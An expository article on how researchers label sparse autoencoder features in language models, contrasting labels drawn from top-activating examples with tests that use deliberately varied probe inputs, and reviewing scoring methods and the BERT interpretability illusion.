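# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features from their activations across varied inputs

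## Sparse autoencoder features and why one strong activation is ambiguous

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers who study language models call these components features, or latents, and treat them as units of explanation because a feature often responds to something a person can name. The features come out of training without names, so a researcher or, more often, another language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description called its label.

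*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) describes researchers and auditors who rely on feature labels to understand a model, audit its behaviour or steer it. But a label is inferred from a small set of texts, and the same texts often support more than one label. Researchers still disagree about what kind of evidence establishes a feature's meaning, and how much they need.

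### Tokens, the residual stream and prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "sorry" is usually a single token, while a rare word may be split into several.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the vector at a position and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention, one part of each layer, copies information from earlier positions to later ones, so a late token's vector can carry traces of all the text before it.

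After the last layer, the model compares the vector with each direction in the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the token's logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The vector at any position therefore has to both describe the text so far and prepare the next token.

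### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons make poor units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, called a direction. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

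Let $x$ be the model's activation vector at one token. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out, the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix has one row $w_i$ for each feature. To get the feature's activation $z_i$ at a token, the SAE takes the dot product of $w_i$ and $x$, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. If $z_i$ is zero, the feature did not fire. The decoder matrix has one column $d_i$ for each feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a bias vector plus the sum of all the $z_i d_i$. There are many more features than numbers in the vector $x$. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses public SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B that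 have 16,384 features for a vector of 2,304 numbers, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without some pressure towards sparsity, the SAE could reconstruct the original vector trivially by giving one feature to each dimension and leaving the rest at zero, which would explain nothing. Sparsity typically leaves a few dozen features active at a token. The loss has no term for the model's next token, so training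 does not require a feature to have any particular effect on the output.

The choice of $\sigma$ determines when a feature fires. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. SAEs that use it usually penalise the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which also shrinks them all. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. The same raw value can therefore be kept in one text and set to zero in another where more features have high values. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pair it with a penalty on the number of active features (the L0 norm). They introduced the threshold because a feature's raw value can be slightly positive when the thing it represents is absent, and ReLU lets these false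 positives through. With TopK or JumpReLU, a zero may be a weak response that the activation function removed.

The size of an activation also depends on how the SAE is scaled. In a ReLU SAE, dividing a feature's encoder weights and bias by ten and multiplying its decoder column by ten cuts the activation to a tenth but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length one, so an activation of 10 means that the feature contributes a vector of length 10. Whether that is large for this feature depends on its peak activation, the highest value it takes on any token in a dataset.

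### The logit lens, steering and ablation

Activations show when a feature fires. Three other tools examine what follows when it does.

The logit lens multiplies a direction by the unembedding matrix as if no layers stood in between. For a feature's decoder direction, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as

$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^{\top}\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the normalisation that the model applies just before it. The result is one score per vocabulary token, and the highest scores (Arad and colleagues keep 20) list the tokens that the feature would most directly promote. The method needs no text at all, which makes it cheap. It can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions when applied to the hidden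 states of BLOOM and GPT Neo, two open models, and warns that a model may represent the same thing differently from one layer to the next. It also ignores indirect effects, those that arise when later layers process what the feature has added. *Query Lens* is an attempt to include them.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, $x \to x + \alpha d_i$, and ablation removes what the feature contributed, $x \to x - z_i d_i$. Ablation shows how the feature affected the output on a text where it fired, while steering shows what effect it can have when strengthened, perhaps well beyond its usual range. Bricken and colleagues used both on a feature that fires on Arabic script. Ablating it on a short Arabic text worsened the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens and improved its prediction of the full stop. They also held the feature at its maximum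 while the model continued a list of numbers, to see whether the continuation fitted the same interpretation.

### Three readings of one activation

Suppose a model is partway through the message "I forgot your birthday and I have no excuse. I am sorry, so", and the most likely next token is "sorry". At the final "so", one feature reaches an activation of 10, close to its highest observed value. This activation alone is not enough to tell what the feature represents.

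It may be a dictionary feature, meaning one tied to a particular word or token form. The activation peaks on "so", two tokens after "sorry", and attention can carry information about "sorry" forward to that position. In that case the rest of the message is irrelevant, and "a sorry state of affairs" would activate the feature just as well. The position of the peak does rule out the strictest version, a feature that fires only on the token "sorry" itself. A researcher who records only the peak activation value for each text can't rule out even that version.

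The feature may instead be a concept detector, which fires when a meaning is present, whatever words or language express it. Here the meaning would be an apology in which the writer admits a fault, offers no excuse and expresses regret. The feature should then activate on "Please forgive me" and on an apology in Serbian.

Or it may be an output-promoting feature, which raises the probability of particular next tokens when active. It may be part of why the model is about to produce "sorry".

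Each reading predicts a high activation on this message. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other, so the activation of 10 does not favor any of the readings. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help much, because ordinary English apologies tend to contain the word "sorry", often more than once. A hundred of them could leave the odds almost unchanged. A set of probe inputs would shift the odds. These are texts written or chosen so that the word, the apology and the upcoming token no longer occur together.

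Real features present the same difficulty. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which introduces a method for generating labels, includes a feature whose strongest token is "forever" across varied contexts. Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method labels it "forever". The examples favour the narrower label, though they cannot exclude a weaker response to "eternal". A label can also leave out necessary context. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier case of a unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still earned a high score.

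The confusion may be common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features got more than half of their activation from those tokens. This is reason to suspect that they are dictionary features, but it isn't proof, because a true detector of apologies would also get much of its activation from "sorry" and a few similar words.

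The output-promoting reading differs from the other two in that it concerns the decoder. If one ignores normalisation and the later layers, the feature changes the logit of "sorry" by

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}(\text{sorry}) \approx z_i\,(u_{\text{sorry}} \cdot d_i)$$

where $u_{\text{sorry}}$ is the unembedding direction for that token. The encoder determines $z_i$, here 10. The decoder determines the product in brackets, and the activation carries no information about it. If the product is zero, the feature adds nothing directly to the logit of "sorry" at an activation of 10 or of 100. If it is large, the feature promotes "sorry" whatever caused it to fire. An output-promoting feature can thus be a dictionary feature or a concept detector as well.

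Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of an encoder row, which reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature activates, and a decoder column, which writes into the stream. Either may carry its own content. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator". A label based only on the activating token, an article, would miss the feature's effect on mathematical vocabulary. Arad and colleagues show a late-layer feature whose top logit-lens tokens are all forms of "hair", none of which appears among the tokens that activate it most.

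Training pulls the encoder and decoder together, because both work on the same vector. Gao and colleagues even initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and Liu and Deng find the two closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs. But a feature's causes and effects can differ even when its encoder and decoder vectors are aligned. For example, a single direction in the residual stream can be present because the text is mathematical and the last word was "the", and can therefore make "denominator" more likely as the next word.

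### Other names, overlaps and features that fit no reading

The division into dictionary features, concept detectors and output-promoting features draws on several literatures whose terms do not match exactly. The single-token feature of Cho and colleagues is the closest to a dictionary feature. To identify one, they take the 20 tokens that activate a feature most and require that the highest activation exceed the next by at least 30% of its own value, that a single word make up at least 60% of the 20, and that the token be a complete word. An informal post, *Symbol-Concept Dissociation in SAE Steering*, uses "symbol readers" for features that track a number written in the prompt, and "concept readers" for features that distinguish texts expressing a personality trait from texts expressing its opposite.

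Arad and colleagues divide features into input features and output features. Their definition of an input feature is narrower than the name suggests, because the tokens that activate the feature most must also be among its top logit-lens tokens. They turn both ideas into scores, which belong with the evidence from outputs. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used "input features" and "action features" for two ways of looking at the same feature. Liu and Deng's "semantic features" may not detect concepts in the sense used here. A feature passes their test if the tokens it aligns with form a tight cluster, and spelling variants such as "http", "HTTP" and "https" can form one.

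Here, "dictionary feature" means only a feature tied to a word or token form. Researchers often use the term more broadly. They call the whole set of decoder directions a dictionary and the search for them dictionary learning, so every SAE feature counts as a dictionary feature.

Overlap between the classes is common, at least by the logit lens. Cho and colleagues found that for 89% of single-token features, the token that activates the feature most is also its top logit-lens token, compared with 12% of the features in their comparison group. Such a feature seems both to detect a token and to promote it. Part of this match may arise because GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token, so a decoder direction that only restores the current token's vector will tend to rank that token first. Ablation is a better test of whether the model's output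 depends on the feature.

Other features fit none of the three readings. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, sometimes on more than half, including some that track a token's position in the text. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 tend to score low both as input features and as output features. Liu and Deng suggest that such a feature could change what a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it, without corresponding to any recognisable input or output token.

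## The case for naming a feature from its strongest examples

Most features get their labels from the texts that activate them most strongly. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls this method the workhorse of practical labelling, since an SAE can have 100,000 to 10 million features, too many to inspect by hand. Another reason to use the strongest activations is that the feature contributes most there and noise is least likely to explain the result.

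### Why strong activations carry more weight

Suppose the decoder columns have length one and a researcher removes one feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the reconstruction. The squared error grows by

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}+z_i d_i\rVert_2^2-\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = z_i^2+2z_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

The last term is small if the existing error has little overlap with the feature's direction. Removing the feature then adds error roughly in proportion to the square of its activation, so removing an activation of 10 adds about a hundred times as much error as removing an activation of 1.

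Strong activations should also influence the model's predictions more. Bricken and colleagues could argue this firmly for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They acknowledge that the argument relies on heuristics for deeper models.

Weak activations are also more often false positives. Bricken and colleagues measured this on their feature for Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Among tokens where the feature is barely active, 25% are Arabic, compared with 98% where its activation is above 5. Weak false positives could still matter if there were enough of them, so the researchers weighted each activation by its size and found that most of the total still came from Arabic text.

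In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and observed that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. A label that ignores weak activations leaves out little if the SAE reconstructs its input almost as well without them.

### From top examples to a label

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the automated method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through the model and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. Strongly activating examples worked better than random ones.

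Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the activating tokens and list their activations. Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer model, then writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common. In the purest form of the method, the 40 excerpts are the ones where the feature fires most strongly.

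At these settings, labelling a million features costs about $200. By contrast, the human annotator in Bricken and colleagues' study judged 162 features and neurons by hand.

The corpus partly determines which features receive a label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on their 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%.

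Newer work still emphasizes the peak activation. *SAEVerbalizer* prompts the model that judges a feature's quality to treat the span with the highest activation as "the primary evidence" and other activating tokens as support.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label can sound plausible and still be wrong, so the last step tests whether it predicts the feature's behaviour on other texts.

In simulation scoring, a language model receives the label and a text and predicts the feature's activation $\hat{z}_t$ at each token $t$. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

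$$r=\frac{\sum_t(\hat{z}_t-\bar{\hat{z}})(z_t-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat{z}_t-\bar{\hat{z}})^2\,\sum_t(z_t-\bar{z})^2}}$$

OpenAI found labels that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, though the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. Researchers often compute the score on a mixture of top examples and random texts, which mainly tests whether the label is enough to distinguish a very strong activation from none.

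Detection scoring is an easier task. The scoring model sees the label and several whole texts, and decides which texts activate the feature, without having to find the activating token. Fuzzing does test at the level of tokens. The scoring model sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5 on both tests. Paulo and colleagues estimate that either one costs at most a fifth as much as simulation.

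In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, described sorting a feature's activating examples by strength and dividing them into ten equal groups, or deciles. For detection, it draws five examples from each decile and adds 20 random texts that don't activate the feature. For fuzzing, it draws seven from each decile, marks the activating tokens in five of them, and marks random non-activating tokens in the other two. Paulo and colleagues later used ten examples per decile and 100 non-activating texts. A label that fits only the strongest tenth of a feature's activations will do badly on this test, but a test on top examples alone would not expose the problem.

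The label for one Gemma feature, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. When "is needed" is marked, the scoring model can identify it as the right kind of verb. Without the marks, the model has little basis for judging whether the feature fires, because such verbs are very common and the label gives no usable context. A label can therefore score well on fuzzing by identifying the right words, even if it omits the circumstances in which the feature fires on them.

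A poor label can also score well on a balanced test. If a label fits 90% of activating texts and 10% of non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.9. But if only one natural text in a thousand activates the feature, then among 100,000 such texts the label fits 90 activating ones and 9,990 non-activating ones. The feature therefore activates on fewer than 1% of the texts that fit the label.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's labels by this stricter standard, under which a neuron must fire on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its label. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates.

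A high score also doesn't show that the model learned anything interesting. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, typical labels scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51. But *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised models scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. A likely reason is that some features are easy to label in any model. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and trained a new SAE on it, they found many features that fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature".

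### Specificity at high and low activations

Templeton and colleagues studied how the fit between a label and its feature changes with activation strength. They chose four features with straightforward labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each feature, they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the text at each activation matched the label. Specificity here is the share of activations that fit the label. EleutherAI calls this the label's recall, because it treats the label as a classifier that should find every activating text.

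The texts that activated the features strongly all matched their labels closely. Texts that activated them weakly matched less closely, though they were often still related. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and the transit feature responded weakly to texts such as mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. A weak activation may mean that the concept is less likely to be present, or that the input is only loosely related to it. The SAE may have separated two features imperfectly, or other features may be interfering. The label may also be slightly wrong, in a way that shows only at low activations. Their results don't show which explanation is right, but the last would count against the view that weak activations are mostly noise. For example, if the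 transit feature represents passage through something, the through-holes are evidence about its meaning.

The grading also starts from texts on which the feature fired, so it cannot measure sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity harder to measure, because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept and because a feature might represent something narrower than its label.

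### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The main objection to relying on top examples predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether a unit's strongest examples suggest the same meaning in different corpora. BERT is an earlier language model from Google, and the researchers represented each sentence by the model's final-layer vector for a special token at the start of the sentence.

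The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, it ranked the sentences in each source by activation and kept the top ten.

Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering dataset began with a date and described events, and those from the novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who had seen only one could have confidently written a label that didn't fit the other two.

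To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, plus 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the random sentence sets. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

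Random directions, which there was no reason to think meaningful, produced top examples as coherent as those of neurons. Coherence among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents what they share.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each corpus covers a narrow range of English, and a linear classifier could use sentence vectors to tell most of the corpora apart. Sentences with similar content also lie close together in BERT's vector space, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to be near each other and share a topic. Finally, people see patterns that may not be there. One annotator reported a pattern for 56% of the directions they examined, while another reported 1.6 patterns per direction.

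Many top examples were also unusual sentences. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others accounted for 48% of the top activations. This weakens the claim that the strongest examples are the cleanest, although the illusion persisted without these outliers.

In any one corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. Far fewer would do so by chance, but most trends found in one corpus did not appear in all the others.

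A defender of top examples can reply that the BERT results came from neurons and random directions, while an SAE is trained to find directions that are rarely active. Bricken and colleagues give this some support. When they sampled from the whole activation range, the median interpretability score on their 14-point scale was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. We therefore cannot use the BERT results to estimate how many SAE labels are illusions. But narrow corpora and clusters of similar texts affect SAE features too. Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored about equally well on two corpora, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. This is only partly reassuring, because BERT's neurons also looked meaningful within each corpus, even though their meaning changed from one corpus to another.

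### Wider samples and several descriptions

One remedy is to also show the explainer weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues had already warned that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one if researchers look only at the top examples. They divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Deciles instead each contain the same number of examples, so if most of a feature's activations are weak, most deciles cover weak activations.

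Paulo and colleagues compared the approaches on more than 500 features. Labels written from top examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73 and a detection score of 0.72, while labels written from examples across the quantiles scored 0.77 and 0.74. The top-example labels were better at excluding texts that don't activate the feature but missed more of the texts that activate it weakly.

The average difference is small, but it can be large for single features. From the top examples of one feature, the explainer labeled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and a label that included these raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The strong examples had suggested that the feature detects a concept, but in the wider sample it looks more like a feature tied to a string of letters.

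For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse label. The feature's top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89 on detection. The label based on examples from the whole range described prepositions and articles instead, and it scored 0.54.

Recent studies often combine the strongest examples with examples from the rest of the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by their peak activation, adds a bin of inactive documents and writes the label from snippets across the bins. A language model then tests the label by reading 50 documents and predicting which bin each came from. The score is the rank correlation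 between the predicted and true bins, so the label has to reflect how strongly the feature fires as well as whether it fires.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. For neuron 221, this would have shown that the description depends on the dataset, but it would have left the researcher with three descriptions and no rule for combining them.

PRISM, the method introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), is designed to give a feature several descriptions. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by mean activation, groups them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model label each cluster. To score a description, it measures how often the feature activates more on text generated to fit the description than on control text. A score of 0.5 is chance.

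For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single label. But choosing the best of five gives PRISM an advantage, and its average description scored 0.65. PRISM showed no gain for SAE features. On GPT-2 Small, its best description tied at 0.57 with a rival method that also uses the feature's effect on the output, and on Gemma it scored 0.54 against the rival's 0.58. This is possibly because PRISM ranks 512-token excerpts by mean activation, which may suit a neuron better than a feature that fires on only a few tokens. PRISM also ignores weak activations, and its descriptions remain tied to the corpus, a limitation noted in the paper.

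### Why more natural text may not settle the meaning

A cautious defender can accept all this and treat labels as provisional. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's work on SAEs, repeats earlier advice to regard automated labels only as hypotheses. But testing a hypothesis properly requires a test that rival hypotheses would fail, and natural text often doesn't provide one.

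For the feature that fired on the apology, the remedies above can fail to show whether it responds to the word "sorry" or to the meaning. Examples from every decile may contain the word, and so may those from a second English corpus. Clustering may divide the examples into apologies to friends, customers and readers that all contain it.

A large corpus contains apologies without "sorry" and uses of "sorry" that are not apologies, but the usual sampling rarely selects them. If "Please forgive me" is missing from the activating examples, the feature may not respond to it, or the phrase may be rare. An apology in Serbian will not appear in an English corpus.

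Paulo and colleagues point out that random texts on which a feature doesn't fire can't show whether it fires on a token everywhere or only in a certain context, because they rarely contain the token. If "sorry" occurs in one excerpt out of 2,000, a set of 100 random excerpts has about a 5% chance of containing it. Nearly all of these excerpts would match neither the label "apologies" nor the label "the word sorry", so the two labels would receive nearly the same score.

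Harder comparisons are more likely to expose a wrong label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 texts on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. If one of these contains "a sorry state of affairs", the label "the word sorry" will be visibly wrong, since it implies that the feature should fire there. But the texts are selected by which features are similar, not by where the two labels disagree.

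A feature's strongest examples may also fail to show how it affects the next word. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model start the next word with a capital letter or might count sentences. Both would produce the same top examples, since in ordinary prose a full stop ends a sentence and a capital follows. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that activated on function words and punctuation with no apparent pattern. The explainer produced a sensible label only after it also received the tokens that the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself".

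## The case for varying the input on purpose

If a corpus contains no apology without the word "sorry", a researcher can write one. The researcher changes one property of a text, keeps the others the same, and checks whether the feature's activation changes. For example, "Please forgive me for forgetting your birthday" is an apology without the word, so it can distinguish between the labels "apology" and "the word 'sorry'", which both fit ordinary apologies.

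Suppose two texts $t$ and $t'$ differ in one property. The evidence is the difference in the feature's activation:

$$\Delta_i = z_i(t') - z_i(t)$$

A difference near zero means the property matters little to the feature in that context. A large difference means either that the property matters or that something else changed along with it. Something else nearly always changes in language, because replacing a word can also alter the text's length, its tokens and what is likely to come next.

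One of Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a useful set of features was that a description of when a feature fires should make sense on varied data, including artificial examples written to test it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing a description on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positive cases but lack the described property.

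### Photographs, written names and drawn curves

Neuroscientists used the method long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a unit (one neuron or a few neighbouring ones) fire, and later showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. The screening pictures suggested a label for the unit, as a feature's top examples do, and the later pictures tested that label.

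One unit in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman. It didn't respond to pictures of someone else dressed as Catwoman, so the costume was not the cause. It also responded to her written name, which looks nothing like her face.

To measure this, the researchers scored each unit by the probability that a random picture of one person or object draws a stronger response than a random picture of anything else, with 0.5 as chance. A unit counted as invariant if its score was higher than those of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 were invariant. Only eight responded selectively to both an individual and the written name, although the researchers showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions, so invariance to one kind of variation may well not extend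 to another.

Another patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", so it apparently responded to what the patient took the building to be. Researchers need similar caution with probe inputs, because a model may fail to register a property that they put into a text.

In sessions of about half an hour, Quian Quiroga and colleagues could try only a tiny portion of the possible pictures. Yet they quickly found pictures that made the units respond, which suggests that each unit responds to other things as well. They therefore did not conclude that each unit stands for one person.

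Artificial networks are easier to test this way. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* took 362 shapes from earlier work on visual neurons and presented them to the units of an image classifier. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1, another image classifier. Many of the natural images that most excited one of these neurons were clocks, so its top examples supported "clocks" about as well as "curves". The researchers drew plain curves, without clocks, and varied their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

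They then drew shapes that were almost curves. An angle made of two straight lines activated the neuron more weakly than a curve did, and the peak activation rose as they rounded the corner step by step.

Cammarata and colleagues distinguish several claims that someone might mean by "this neuron detects curves." Causality means that the neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curve, and purity means that it has no meaningful second function. They regard the drawn stimuli as their most compelling evidence for generality. For purity they relied partly on natural images, and one researcher labelled over 800 of these by hand across the whole activation range. In text, paraphrases and translations mainly test generality, and near-misses help with causality. But no set of hand-written sentences can show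 that a feature responds to nothing else, so researchers still need a wide sample of natural text.

The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations. A researcher who had drawn only one curve might have picked an unrepresentative one, and testing a feature on a single sentence carries the same risk.

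### Kinds of probe input

One way to vary the input is to use the same word in another sense. For example, "a sorry state of affairs" contains the token "sorry" but isn't an apology. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. They kept only words that GPT-2 small treats as a single token, put each sentence into a fixed template and read the activations at the shared word. If the SAE separates meanings, the most active feature should be the same in a same-meaning pair and different in the others.

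The test needs both pairs that differ in meaning and pairs where the feature should stay the same. An SAE that activates at random does as well as possible on the different-meaning pairs, because two randomly chosen features almost never match, and fails only on the other pairs. A researcher testing one feature likewise needs some changes to the input that should turn it off and some that should leave its activation unchanged.

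The layer also matters. Minegishi and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 small separate the senses of a word better from around the sixth of its twelve layers onward. A feature from an early layer may therefore fail to separate them only because the model has not yet computed which sense applies. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the most active feature at a word may have nothing to do with its meaning. This is a reason to follow one chosen feature across both sentences when labeling it.

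**Paraphrase and translation** change the words but keep the meaning. A paraphrase usually leaves some vocabulary and grammar in place, while a translation can replace nearly every token. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, after removing any English in brackets. The Golden Gate feature fired strongly on each, and had the highest average activation of any feature. The Russian sentence is a harder test than the Greek one, because it translates the name into the Russian words for golden gates, while the Greek one spells out the sound of "Golden Gate" in Greek letters. Serbian allows a closer comparison, since a writer can switch alphabets and so change the tokens without changing any words.

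"Better safe than" makes "sorry" the likely next word, though the text contains neither that word nor an apology. If the feature fires at "than", it may be tracking the upcoming token. The complementary test uses an apology that clearly continues with some other word.

Varied inputs can show whether a feature responds to instances of something, mentions of it, or both. "Forgive me for forgetting" is an apology, while "She apologised to him for forgetting" reports one. Words can also be mentioned without being used, as in "The word 'sorry' has five letters". Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with a security flaw and to discussions of such flaws. Calling one of them a detector of insecure code would leave out its response to discussions, and examples drawn only from code would not reveal the omission.

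**Matched neutral controls.** Here the researcher takes an ordinary text and compares it with a copy that contains the suspected trigger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this to features that seem to detect reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the researchers chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and general web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into the web text. They expressed the shift in standard deviations:

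$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{injected}}-\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's peak activation in a text. Between 45% and 90% of the features shifted by at least 0.2, which is conventionally a small effect. The share with a large effect, 0.8 or more, was between 23% and 66% in the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model. The lower figures are the safer ones, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept each feature's strongest result, which makes a small effect easier to find by chance. Insertion also disrupts the sentence. Putting unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much of the shift comes from the disruption.

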